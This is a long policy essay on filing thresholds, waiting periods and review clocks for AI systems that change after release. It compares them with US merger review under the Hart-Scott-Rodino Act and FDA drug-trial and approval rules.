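# Notification thresholds and waiting periods for deploying AI systems that keep changing

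## How filing-and-review rules work, and how deployed AI systems change

A filing-and-review rule legally requires a firm to tell a public authority about an action, and often to delay it while officials review it. Governments use such rules for company mergers, trials of new drugs, exports of sensitive technology and new industrial chemicals, and in recent years several have begun to apply them to AI models. Most of the older rules assume one decision about one fixed thing, such as a single merger or a chemical whose formula stays the same after review.

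An AI model's provider, the company that runs it, may retrain it, rewrite its instructions or give it new tools while the public goes on using it under the same name. OpenAI's *Changelog* records changes to the service through which other firms' software uses the company's models. OpenAI released a model called "chat-latest" on that service on 5 May 2026, and by 6 August it had replaced the model under that name with a newer version three times.

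A legislator has to decide which of these changes firms should report to an authority, and which should wait for its review. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, ask a similar question about users, such as doctors who rely on a diagnostic system. They reject telling users about every change, which overwhelms them with trivial details; telling them nothing, which leaves them trusting a system that no longer behaves as they learned to expect; and stopping all updates, which leaves the system outdated as the world changes. The same objections apply to an authority, which can also make a firm wait.

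### The five parts of a rule

A hypothetical law would require ski lift operators to file before running a chairlift faster than five metres a second. Speed is the law's trigger, the event or measured level that obliges a firm to file. An operator whose lift never exceeds that speed would not have to file, however old the lift is.

The contents of the filing are what the firm must hand over. In the lift example, they are drawings of the new motor, the results of a brake test and the name of the responsible engineer. The review covers the lift only as these documents describe it on one date. If the operator replaces the brakes a month later, the test results in the file no longer describe the brakes on the lift.

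The review clock is the authority's deadline, together with the rules for starting, pausing and extending it. In the invented law, the authority has 30 days from the day the file is complete. The clock stops while officials wait for the operator to answer a question, and they may extend it once, by 15 days. The waiting period is the time during which the firm must keep the lift at its old speed. A law can also set a review clock without a waiting period, in which case officials review a lift that is already running faster.

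If the waiting period ends without a decision, the default outcome applies. In the invented law, the operator may speed up the lift on day 31. A stricter law would keep the lift at its old speed until the authority approved the change in writing. *The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law*, by Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma, describes both silence that counts as approval and silence that counts as refusal, and notes that no legal system relies on only one of them. Approval by silence gives firms certainty and pushes officials to meet their deadlines. The OECD's *Towards a roadmap for simplifying business licensing procedures*, a chapter of advice to Romania, recommends it for those reasons, but would exclude licences that involve checks on health, safety or the environment. By that reasoning, an AI rule meant to protect public safety would treat silence as refusal. A slow authority would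 then delay every change, including repairs to a faulty model.

The remaining part is the remedy, a condition or change that the firm accepts so that the authority will let it proceed. The lift operator might agree to keep to the old speed whenever the wind exceeds 50 kilometres an hour. That condition suits the lift as it was during the review. If the operator later fits heavier chairs, someone has to notice that the wind limit may no longer be right.

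### Notice, notice with a wait, and licensing

These parts combine into three common forms. Under a plain notice rule, the firm tells the authority and may act at once, and some of these rules let it report afterwards. Under notice with a wait, the firm files, waits a fixed period, and may then act unless the authority has objected. Under licensing, the firm may not act until the authority approves.

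In practice, notice with a wait differs from licensing mostly in what happens if the authority does not act. When an authority has too few staff to examine every case, the unexamined ones go ahead under notice with a wait but are held back under licensing. A firm cannot tell which rule it faces from the statute's name alone, because a "licence" that takes effect after two months without a response from the authority works as notice with a wait.

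One authority can use several types of rule at once. SEPA's *Types of authorisation*, a guide from Scotland's environmental regulator, sets out four levels. For some low-risk activities, a firm only has to follow published rules, without contacting the regulator. For others, it must notify SEPA and is authorised as soon as it does. For a registration, SEPA has 28 days to do a simple assessment, and for a permit it has four months to do a rigorous one. Under fixed rules like those at the lowest level, an AI provider could make many small changes without filing for each. This option is easy to overlook in debates about AI, where the choice often seems to be between filing and no rule at all. An authority can also approve a list of updates in advance, as some medical device regulators do.

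An operator in Scotland with several activities needs only one authorisation, at the level its most demanding activity requires. AI providers often bundle many changes into one release. Under the same principle, a single risky component would put the whole release through the slower review. The provider would then have a reason to ship that component separately, which the authority might also prefer.

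### The two errors a trigger can make

A trigger can catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. Under the invented law, a new chairlift with excellent brakes that runs at 5.2 metres a second needs a filing, while a forty-year-old lift with worn brakes that runs at 4.8 does not. Lowering the limit to four metres a second would catch the old lift, but also many sound ones. Moving a threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the law would have to use a measure closer to the danger, such as stopping distance, which would require testing every lift.

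*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the same difficulty for AI. It observes that most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a sharp line, so a usable threshold is a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. The OECD similarly warns that broad categories can overlook high-risk activities or burden low-risk ones.

When a system changes often, a rule that covers too many changes or too few does more harm. Suppose a provider changes its system 200 times a year, and five of those changes make it noticeably more dangerous. A rule that covers every change produces 200 filings, 195 of them harmless. If officials spend two working days on each filing, they need 400 working days a year, or nearly two full-time reviewers for one company. A rule that covers only new models might produce six filings a year, and would miss any of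 the five dangerous changes that came as a new tool or a new set of instructions.

An authority also cannot sort changes by what the provider intends them to do. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a mid-2025 update to o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of its answers. OpenAI withdrew the update within a week because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. A trigger based only on an update's stated purpose would have let this change through. By contrast, in February 2026 OpenAI made two models run about 40 per cent faster for its business customers without changing their weights. A trigger that covered any change to the running service would have caught that speed-up, which was probably harmless.

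### Weights and training compute

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Training sets the weights. A program gives the model a passage, measures how far off its prediction of the next word was, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. The total number of additions and multiplications this takes is the model's training compute. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point.

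A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training text, and the result by six. For a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A machine that performed a billion billion operations a second would need about ten weeks for that.

Legislators like training compute as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, without any agreement on how to test for danger. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, AI-specific thresholds were based mainly on training compute as of January 2025. It has since become a worse proxy for capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues, 2026) uses the compute of "pre-training", the long first phase of training, as its example of a proxy that can go wrong. Reinforcement learning, a different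 kind of training, and the computation a model uses while it answers have both grown in relative importance.

Training compute is also a poor measure of updates, because little that a provider does to a model after its original training changes the figure much. A short round of extra training adds a tiny fraction to the total, and new instructions add nothing. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds are a useful first screen at the training stage, but not a system for regulating what happens later.

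Providers change a model's weights in several ways. They retrain the model on new data, or fine-tune it, which means training it more briefly on selected examples, often to adjust its style or what it refuses. They also compress models to make them cheaper to run. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, while distillation trains a smaller model to imitate and replace a larger one. A compressed model can respond much like the original to ordinary requests but differently to harder or rarer ones.

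### Snapshots and aliases

Engineers use two kinds of name to keep track of these versions. Each snapshot, or fixed version of a model, has its own name. An alias is a name that stays the same while the provider can change which snapshot it refers to. The broader family name, such as GPT-5, covers a whole product line.

A model's name may not show whether it refers to a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for software developers, explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot, because the company changed its naming scheme in between. A filing that gave only the first name could therefore describe different models on different days. The second name would keep identifying the same weights, since Anthropic keeps them fixed for the life of a snapshot's name. Updates to the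 surrounding software can still occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

### What surrounds the weights

People always use an AI model as part of a system in which other software prepares the model's input, checks its output and controls what it may do. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists the parts of that system that a provider can change after release, and argues that existing obligations apply mainly to the model, while many of the changes happen outside it. Some providers make such changes without announcing them.

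The system prompt is a standing set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Rewriting it takes minutes and doesn't require retraining the model. In January 2026, OpenAI used a new system prompt to make the default personality of its chat model GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A developer could also change a few sentences of the prompt to instruct a model to give medical dosages freely or to refuse to give them.

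Safety classifiers are separate programs, often small models themselves, that screen what users send and what the model returns, and block what they classify as dangerous. If a provider loosens a classifier, users get answers that the model could already produce but the classifier had blocked. In retrieval, a search program finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. If a company adds its legal archive to the search, it will get different answers even though the model hasn't changed.

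Tools let a model search the web, operate a computer or run programs instead of only writing text. In February 2026 OpenAI gave outside developers a hosted shell, which lets a model run commands on a computer that OpenAI supplies. A model that could previously only write a harmful command for a person to type can execute it with such a tool. Adding such a tool seems a better candidate for a filing than most rounds of fine-tuning, but a trigger that measures only training would miss it.

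Many products also contain a router, a component that chooses which model answers each message. In 2025 OpenAI was using one to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. In October of that year, after an update to the faster GPT-5 Instant, the company began sending those conversations to that model instead. This applied when a user had selected the automatic setting or a model that does not reason step by step, so someone who had picked another such model could get an answer from GPT-5 Instant.

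The provider can also change how much computation a model uses per answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and more steps often give a better result on a hard problem. Raising the limit on these steps can therefore make the same weights more capable, including at harmful tasks, and lowering it can make them less capable. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two of its settings because users preferred faster replies. The same update shortened a third setting, Extended, by mistake, so users who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it than before until the company restored the setting on 4 February. A duty to file planned changes would have covered the two deliberate reductions but not the accidental one.

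### Changes that no one makes deliberately

A system's behaviour can also shift when the provider changes nothing. New kinds of users bring new requests. If pharmacists start using an assistant that its maker tested on school homework, its error rate on drug interactions now matters most, and nobody has measured it. The web pages that a search tool reads change daily. Some assistants also keep a memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations that the software feeds back to the model. After six months, such an assistant may treat a user quite differently from how it did on the first day, even with the same weights and system prompt.

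Copies of one system can also behave differently from site to site because the local data, update schedule or installation differs, as Ferrario and Hatherley mention. Two hospitals can run nominally the same product and get different results, in which case one filing with one set of test results does not describe both copies.

None of these shifts involves a decision by the provider, so a trigger tied to the provider's actions will not catch them. To detect them, an authority needs a trigger based on measured behaviour, such as a fall in accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and must require someone to keep measuring. A fixed set can still miss some shifts, since the system would continue to do well on the homework questions after the pharmacists had started using it.

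## Merger review: size thresholds and a 30-day wait

A merger is easier to describe in a filing than an AI system that keeps changing, because one company usually buys another on a single day at a single price. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to large deals to file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait before completing the deal. Before the Act, companies could merge first and face the authorities afterwards. Enforcement officials complained that customers suffered while a case was in court, and that splitting up a merged company was like "trying to unscramble an omelet", as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026).

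Regulators review mergers before they close because mergers are hard to undo afterward. This reasoning applies to some AI releases better than to others. A provider can withdraw a bad update to a model it runs itself, but nobody can recall weights that a company has published for download. The case for a waiting period is therefore stronger for published weights.

### One deal from filing to court

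Whether the Act requires a filing depends mainly on the deal's value. The threshold has been $133.9 million since February 2026. Cintas, an American company that rents out work uniforms, has been trying to buy its competitor UniFirst for $5.5 billion, about forty times that amount. Deals worth between one and about four times the threshold need a filing only if the companies are also of a minimum size. Congress set the threshold at $50 million in 2000, and the FTC now adjusts it every year in line with the growth of the economy. According to an FTC analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service, only 15 to 20 per cent of American deals need a filing.

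Deal value is a crude measure of harm to competition. A company that pays $5 billion for a firm in an unrelated industry normally has to file, while one that pays $100 million for its only local rival does not. Deal value is still useful because the parties usually know the price before they file, whereas officials can take months to work out which companies compete with each other.

The buyer and seller each file a form with both agencies. It covers their revenues by industry, the areas where both sell, and any studies they have made of the deal. The buyer also pays a fee, which reaches $2.46 million for the largest deals.

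The companies then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers cash directly to the target's shareholders. According to the FTC, the reviewing agency can end the wait early, let it run out or ask for more information. The agencies suspended early termination in February 2021 and brought it back four years later. If the agency does nothing, the companies may close the deal when the wait ends. By contrast, an American firm with a new chemical has to keep waiting if the authority misses its deadline.

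Thirty days is a short time to judge a large merger. Former FTC chair Lina Khan argued that the period dates from a time when filings were fewer and simpler, and a 2022 bill would have extended it to 120 days. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260* (Robinson, 2026) adds up the FTC's preliminary monthly counts and gets 2,555 reported deals in the year to September 2026, or about 213 a month.

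Companies can give officials more time by withdrawing the filing and resubmitting it. They pay no second fee if they refile within two business days, according to the National Law Review, and they may do this only once. For example, the wait for a filing received on 2 March 2026 ends on 1 April. If the buyer withdraws it that day and refiles on 3 April, the new wait ends on 4 May, because the thirtieth day is a Sunday. A buyer has reason to accept the delay if another month might resolve the officials' doubts and avoid a longer investigation.

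That longer investigation begins with a "second request", a demand for internal documents and data that the agency must issue before the first wait ends. From 2001 to 2020 the agencies sent one in about 3 per cent of reported deals, which would be about 77 deals a year at the 2026 volume. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on the filing form cites a 2014 American Bar Association report, which estimated that a second request cost recipients $4.3 million on average and added 7.9 months.

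The companies may not close the deal until both have "substantially complied" with the request and, normally, another 30 days have passed, so a company that is slow to hand over documents lengthens its own wait. If it hasn't certified its answer 18 months after filing, the filing expires and both companies must file again.

The reviewing agency often needs more than 30 days to read what the companies have sent, so the companies may sign a timing agreement, promising not to close before a later date. Cintas and UniFirst had both certified compliance about two months before the FTC and several states sued to stop their deal on 2 December 2026. The statutory 30 days had presumably run out a month before the suit, so the companies had probably agreed to wait longer. The Justice Department has introduced a new model timing agreement to focus its investigations on the key issues early, Law360 reports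 in *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews*. It also offers a "targeted" second request.

The FTC had to sue because neither agency can block a merger on its own. Unless a court order stops them, the companies may complete the merger when the wait ends. The FTC used to seek a temporary order from a federal court and then try the merger before its own administrative judge. It now challenges mergers only in the federal courts, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. Cintas says its deal is lawful and will fight the case.

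A filing can achieve only so much, because the agency must still win in court to block a deal. In a 2023 study of hospital mergers, Brand and colleagues found that prices rose after some mergers that the FTC had investigated through second requests. The FTC knew about these deals from the filings but lacked either the resources or strong enough evidence to stop them. An AI authority with the same powers would have only weeks to persuade a judge that a model is dangerous, at a point when few people had used it.

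The agencies can still sue over a merger after the waiting period ends, though they rarely do. The same power would be useful for AI, because it would let an authority act on harms that appeared only after release.

### Acting without clearance

The wait protects competition only if the companies remain separate while it lasts. Two oil companies, XCL Resources and Verdun Oil, took over decisions at a third, EP Energy, before the wait to buy it had ended, including halting its plans for new wells. In January 2025 the three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, then a record for this kind of violation. An AI provider might do the equivalent by giving an update to a tenth of its customers during the review. A law would need to specify whether that counts as release.

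A much larger penalty is awaiting a judge's approval. The private equity firm KKR has agreed to pay $250 million over the Justice Department's allegation that it made incomplete or inaccurate filings for at least 16 deals in 2021 and 2022. HedgeCo.Net's *KKR Agreed a Record $250 Million Civil Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) reports that KKR filed nothing for at least two of these deals. KKR disputes the department's account and expects outside law firms to reimburse the money. Robinson lists a court deadline on 22 December. Most of the allegations concern the quality of the filings, including altered documents, which matters because an authority with 30 days to decide depends heavily on what the company chooses to submit.

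### Settlements

Many contested mergers end in a settlement. The companies may agree to a divestiture, selling part of the combined business to another firm that will compete with them, or to conduct terms, such as a promise to keep supplying a rival. A divestiture is largely finished once the sale closes, but someone has to monitor compliance with conduct terms for years.

*The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017) reviewed 89 of the agency's merger orders. Staff studied 50 of these in depth, mainly by interviewing the buyers of the divested businesses, their competitors and customers, and collecting sales figures. They concluded that more than 80 per cent of the 50 had maintained or restored competition. Every divestiture of a complete, running business succeeded, compared with about 70 per cent of those where the buyer received only selected assets. However, the agency was evaluating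 its own orders, and a buyer's view of how well it competes is weaker evidence than the prices customers paid.

*Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015), by the economist John Kwoka, pools published studies of prices after individual mergers. It finds that prices rose on average even where the agencies had imposed remedies, and rose more under conduct terms than after divestitures. Vita and Osinski, two FTC economists, objected in a 2018 review that the sample was small, came from a few industries and could not support general conclusions about enforcement. Their objection is strong against Kwoka's averages but is a weaker defense of conduct terms, for which neither study offers much support.

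Most conditions that an AI provider could accept are conduct terms, such as a promise to keep a safety classifier running or to withhold a tool from new users. The provider's next update could make either promise ineffective without breaking it. For instance, the new model might phrase dangerous answers in a way that the classifier doesn't recognise.

Remedies also change the deal while officials are reviewing it. In March 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on whether companies that propose a remedy late in the process should have to submit a new or supplementary filing. The same question would arise if an AI provider retrained its model to satisfy a reviewer.

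### Buying shares a little at a time

Some buyers acquire a company through many small share purchases, and the rules for them are the closest that merger law comes to repeated updates. Under the Act alone, once a buyer's holding passed the basic threshold, every further purchase would need a filing, even of a single share. The agencies saw in 1978 that this would produce far more filings than they needed. They also wanted to look again as a holding grew. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2005) lists the five levels at which a new filing is due. In the dollars of 2000, with approximate 2026 values alongside, they are:

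| Level of total holding | 2000 dollars | 2026 dollars (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| First value level | over $50 million | $134 million |
| Second value level | $100 million | $268 million |
| Third value level | $500 million | $1.34 billion |
| 25% of the shares | if worth over $1 billion | if worth over $2.7 billion |
| 50% of the shares | if worth over $50 million | if worth over $134 million |

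Suppose an investor buys all of a $2 billion company in 200 purchases of $10 million each, while the share price and the thresholds stay constant. The investor must file and wait before the fourteenth purchase, which would bring the holding to $140 million; before the twenty-seventh, which would bring it to $270 million; and before the hundredth, which would bring it to half the shares. A buyer who already holds half doesn't need to file again, so the 200 purchases require three filings.

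These clearances have two time limits. The buyer must reach the level it filed for within one year after the wait ends, or file again. Once it has reached that level, it may keep buying up to the next one without another filing until five years after the wait ends. A buyer that already plans to go further can name a higher level in its first filing, and needs no second filing if it reaches that level within the year. In an example from *Part 803—Transmittal Rules* in the eCFR, the federal government's online text of its regulations, a buyer files for the $100 million level and is still below it a year later. It may go on buying smaller amounts, but must file and wait again before it reaches $100 million.

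A buyer can't escape merger review by splitting one large purchase into twenty small ones, because officials count the total it will hold afterwards. An AI rule that assessed each update separately would let a provider make a large change through many small ones, deliberately or not.

Shares are easy to add up because they are all measured on one scale, but a new tool, a rewritten system prompt and a round of fine-tuning have no common scale. Two updates can also partly cancel each other out. An authority that wanted to copy the share rule would have to compare the current system with the version it last reviewed, using a measure on which a given distance means roughly the same amount of danger. The one-year expiry would be much easier to copy because it depends only on how much time has passed.

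A rule modelled on the share rule would also miss drift in AI systems. If the share price doubles, a holding can pass a threshold without any purchase, and the owner does not have to file until it next buys. That is tolerable for shares, because the owner's percentage of the votes has not changed. But drift in an AI system can be as harmful as a change the provider makes.

### What happened below the threshold

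Congress raised the basic filing threshold from $15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001, partly in response to complaints that too many deals needed a filing. The number of notified transactions fell from nearly 5,000 in fiscal 2000 to 1,104 in fiscal 2003, according to a later FTC count, partly because the end of the dot-com boom had reduced the number of mergers.

*Stealth Consolidation* (2019), by the economist Thomas Wollmann, compares newly exempt deals with larger ones that still required a filing, before and after the exemption. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between companies in the same industry then rose sharply among them compared with the larger deals. The law against anticompetitive mergers still applied to all these deals, so the most likely explanation is that companies expected no one to investigate. The study does not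 show how many of the extra mergers raised prices, and two firms with the same industry code may not compete because they sell in different cities. It is still good evidence that a filing duty changes what companies do, in addition to giving officials information.

Companies can also adjust a deal to stay under the notification threshold. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma tracked drug projects after one pharmaceutical company bought another. Acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own products were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue in development than those that didn't. The economists estimated that in 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their sample, the buyer aimed to shut down a future competitor.

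They then looked at deal values close to the filing threshold. Purchases of overlapping projects clustered just below it, while other drug acquisitions showed no comparable cluster. A general preference for avoiding paperwork should have produced clustering in both groups, so the pattern suggests that the buyers with most to fear from a review were avoiding one. These findings come from one industry, in which outsiders can follow a project from one trial to the next, and provide little evidence of how common the practice is elsewhere.

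Developers can avoid a training-compute threshold in a similar way, by planning a run to finish just under it. A trigger based on test results would be harder to plan around, but a provider could repeat the test until the model passed, or train it on similar questions.

A company can avoid the trigger by changing the form of a deal as well as its size. In a "reverse acquihire", it hires another firm's key employees and licenses that firm's technology without buying the firm. The agencies' March 2026 request for comments covers these arrangements too. Similarly, a provider could avoid an AI law that covered only "new models" by calling each new model an update.

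### The longer filing form

The form is the other part of the Act that officials can adjust, but their latest revision failed in court. In 2024 the FTC adopted a longer version, which took effect in February 2025. It required companies to explain why they were merging, describe where their products overlapped and supply more internal documents. The agency estimated that the average filing would take 105 hours to complete, up from 37. At $583 an hour for executives and lawyers, the extra 68 hours would cost $39,644 per filing, or $139.3 million a year based on the 3,515 filings in fiscal 2023.

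Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued, and on 12 February 2026 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the new form. The Act lets the FTC demand information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a merger may be illegal. Judge Jeremy Kernodle relied on earlier rulings about power plants and fishing boats to hold that these words require the benefits of a demand to reasonably outweigh its costs.

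The FTC claimed that the new form would catch harmful mergers that the old one missed. Its lawyer was repeatedly asked for an example but could not name one from the old form's 46 years. The agency called this test "insanely lofty", but Judge Kernodle replied that the FTC itself had justified the rule by the mergers it would catch. The FTC also claimed that the form would save staff time. Kernodle found no evidence of how much, and noted that about 92 per cent of reported deals lead to no investigation, so most companies would pay for a benefit that could arise only in the other 8 per cent. He also faulted the agency for not explaining why it could not rely on voluntary requests or second requests, which fall on far fewer companies.

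The demand for an example is hard to meet, because officials seldom go back to study a merger that a poor form led them to overlook, and so they have few missed cases to show a judge. The FTC, however, had told the public that it had compared past filings and found information that would have changed its decisions, but it gave the court no details. An agency that kept records of such cases from the start could better defend a longer form.

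If an AI provider had to file even the short merger form for each of 200 changes a year, at 37 hours per form, the filings would take 7,400 hours, the work of about four full-time employees. The merger agencies limit the burden by requiring a short form for all reported deals and demanding much more information only for the 3 per cent that worry them.

The FTC appealed, but on 19 March the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused to keep the longer form in force in the meantime. The American Antitrust Institute, in its *AAI Letter re HSR Rule Litigation* (2026), urged the agency to pursue the appeal vigorously. Ten days later the FTC asked the court to pause the appeal. The court paused it until 31 December 2026, with status updates every 60 days, according to MLex's *Court stays proceedings in US FTC appeal of US Chamber win* (2026). The FTC aims to publish any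 new proposal by the end of the year, but a final rule would take months more. In *Pre-2025 HSR rules to stay in place for now* (2026), DLA Piper expects the old requirements to last into 2027. Companies may still use the longer form.

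## Drug trials and drug approval: staged exposure and review deadlines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, can stop a drug trial with its own order, whereas the FTC has to persuade a judge before it can stop a merger. A company developing a drug goes through two FDA reviews, each with its own deadline. The first requires notice and a waiting period. The company files an investigational new drug application and may begin testing the drug on people after 30 days unless the agency objects. The second is a licensing review, and the company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline.

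The stricter rule for sales makes sense because far more people are at risk. In a first trial, doctors give the drug to a few dozen people and watch them closely, whereas an approved drug can reach millions of patients.

### The 30-day clock and the clinical hold

The application contains the results of animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug, and the written plan of the trial, called the protocol. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, or sooner if the agency says so. Until then, the trial's doctors may not give the drug to anyone, and the sponsor (the company or university responsible for the trial) may not ship it to them without permission.

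Officials can block the trial during those 30 days, or interrupt it later, by ordering a clinical hold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification*, a hold on a proposed trial means nobody may receive the drug. A hold on a trial already under way stops recruitment, and patients taking the drug normally have to stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. Officials can also order a partial hold. The National Institutes of Health guide *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) gives the example of a sponsor that may keep treating enrolled patients but not recruit new ones.

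The FDA can order a hold if a drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. An AI authority with the same power could delay a release over missing test results, without first proving that the model was dangerous.

Holds take effect immediately. When the FDA revised these rules in 1987, one commenter wanted most holds to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The FDA replied that its procedures had to suit a process that gives reviewers little time. A trial can begin 30 days after the agency is notified, and its direction or scope can change greatly once it has begun.

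To get a hold lifted, the sponsor has to answer every issue the FDA raised. A 1997 law gives the agency 30 calendar days to reply to a complete response (Federal Register, 1998). If a response is incomplete, staff tell the sponsor within 14 days, and the 30-day period doesn't start (FDA, *Manual of Policies and Procedures*, 2018).

Suppose the FDA receives an application on 2 March and orders a hold on 25 March. It must explain its reasons in full by 24 April. The sponsor responds on 11 May but overlooks one issue, and learns of the omission by 25 May. It sends a complete response on 15 June, and the FDA must answer by 15 July, four and a half months after receiving the application instead of the original 30 days.

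If the FDA does nothing in the first 30 days, a trial may begin, but once the FDA has put a trial on hold, it may resume only with the agency's permission. An AI law could similarly let most updates go ahead after a short wait and require approval only for those in which officials had found a specific problem. A slow authority would then delay far fewer repairs than if every update needed approval.

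### Why trials grow in stages

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (2012) describes the three phases that drug trials usually have before approval. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people and examines how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients with the disease it is meant to treat. Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand people and gathers the evidence doctors need to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks.

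Small trials protect people from a drug that turns out to be dangerous, but they also miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one person in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once among n people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| People taking the drug | Chance of seeing the side effect at least once |
|---|---|
| 60 | 6% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A side effect that occurs in one person in 10,000 has only a 26 per cent chance of appearing among 3,000 people. The FDA therefore approves drugs before anyone can know about their rarest harms, which is one reason it asks for studies afterwards.

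An AI provider can widen exposure in the same way by giving an update to 1 per cent of its users first. If the service handles 10 million conversations a day, that group produces 100,000 of them. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would have a 95 per cent chance of occurring at least once within three days. Someone would still have to recognise it, and a chatbot user who receives a wrong dosage may never find out, whereas doctors in a drug trial examine every patient on a schedule.

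For each new phase, a sponsor adds a protocol to its existing application instead of filing a new one. The phase may begin once the sponsor has sent the protocol to the FDA and an ethics board has approved it. The 30-day wait applies only to the original application, although officials can still order a hold at any time.

### Changing a trial that has begun

The FDA requires a drug trial's sponsor to file a protocol amendment before making certain changes to the trial. In Phase 1, the sponsor must file for any change that significantly affects participants' safety. In later phases, it must also file for changes that significantly affect the trial's scope or scientific quality. *Protocol Amendments*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists examples, including a higher dose, a significant increase in the number of participants and the removal of a control group. A sponsor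 must also file if it adds or drops a safety test.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the sponsor must submit such a change to the FDA and get the ethics board's approval before making it, in either order. The FDA only needs to be notified, and there is no fixed waiting period. The board, often based at the hospital running the trial, reviews every significant change, and the FDA intervenes when a change concerns it. An AI law could divide the work similarly between a local reviewer and a central authority, though it would need to ensure that the local reviewer was independent of the provider.

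A sponsor may make a change right away if it is meant to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants, such as a dose that is making them ill. It must then tell the FDA and the ethics board. An AI provider needs a similar exception so that it can withdraw a faulty update without waiting for permission. The exception depends on the purpose of the change, which the provider could misstate, but the later filing lets officials check. Adding a new doctor to carry out an existing protocol normally requires only a notice within 30 days of the addition.

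Sponsors can avoid many amendments by running an adaptive trial, in which the protocol states in advance how the trial may change as results come in. For example, a protocol might assign 400 patients to three doses or a placebo and have an independent committee compare the groups after the first 200. It would state exactly what the committee measures and how poor a dose's result must be for the trial to drop it. Dropping a dose under that rule needs no amendment, because the sponsor is following the plan the FDA already has. Adding a fourth dose that the plan didn't mention would need one.

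The sponsor has to set the rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, it might choose the rule that made the drug look best, and a lucky early result could be mistaken for a real effect. Regulators apply a similar idea to planned updates of AI medical devices.

### Reporting unexpected reactions

Sponsors must also report unplanned events. If a patient has a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, the sponsor must tell the FDA and all the trial's doctors within 15 calendar days of determining that the reaction needs reporting. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must tell the FDA within seven calendar days of first learning of it.

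A reaction counts as unexpected if the sponsor's brochure for the trial's doctors does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. The sponsor must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a listed serious reaction. A similar rule could catch drift in AI systems. A provider would file a list of known failures and their rates at release, then report within days any new serious failure or large increase in the rate of a known one. Without the original list, officials and the provider could disagree about which failures were expected.

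### Deadlines for approving a drug

After the trials, the company applies for permission to sell the drug. The application can run to 100,000 pages. Before 1992 the FDA had no deadline for decisions, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide nine out of ten applications by a target date. The target for standard drugs was 12 months and later became ten. For priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, it is six months. Since 2012, the review period for most wholly new drugs has started 60 days after the application arrives.

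The FDA doesn't automatically approve a drug when it misses a review target, but it has reason to avoid missing targets. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, note that tens of millions of dollars in fees for staff depended on meeting them. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the Act to 9.9 months in the years 2012 to 2022, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Some of this improvement presumably came from the extra reviewers rather than the targets.

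*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, a 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, examined whether officials who hurry to meet a deadline overlook dangers. It compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The study found that 14 per cent of the near-deadline drugs and 3 per cent of the others had serious problems once on the market, such as a safety withdrawal or a new "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label.

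The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged leaving out four or five black box warnings, but replied that the agency's own records had missed warnings too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected rates for 1993 to 2005, with serious problems in 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 5 per cent of the 226 others. Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, disputed the finding in a letter to the journal that had published it.

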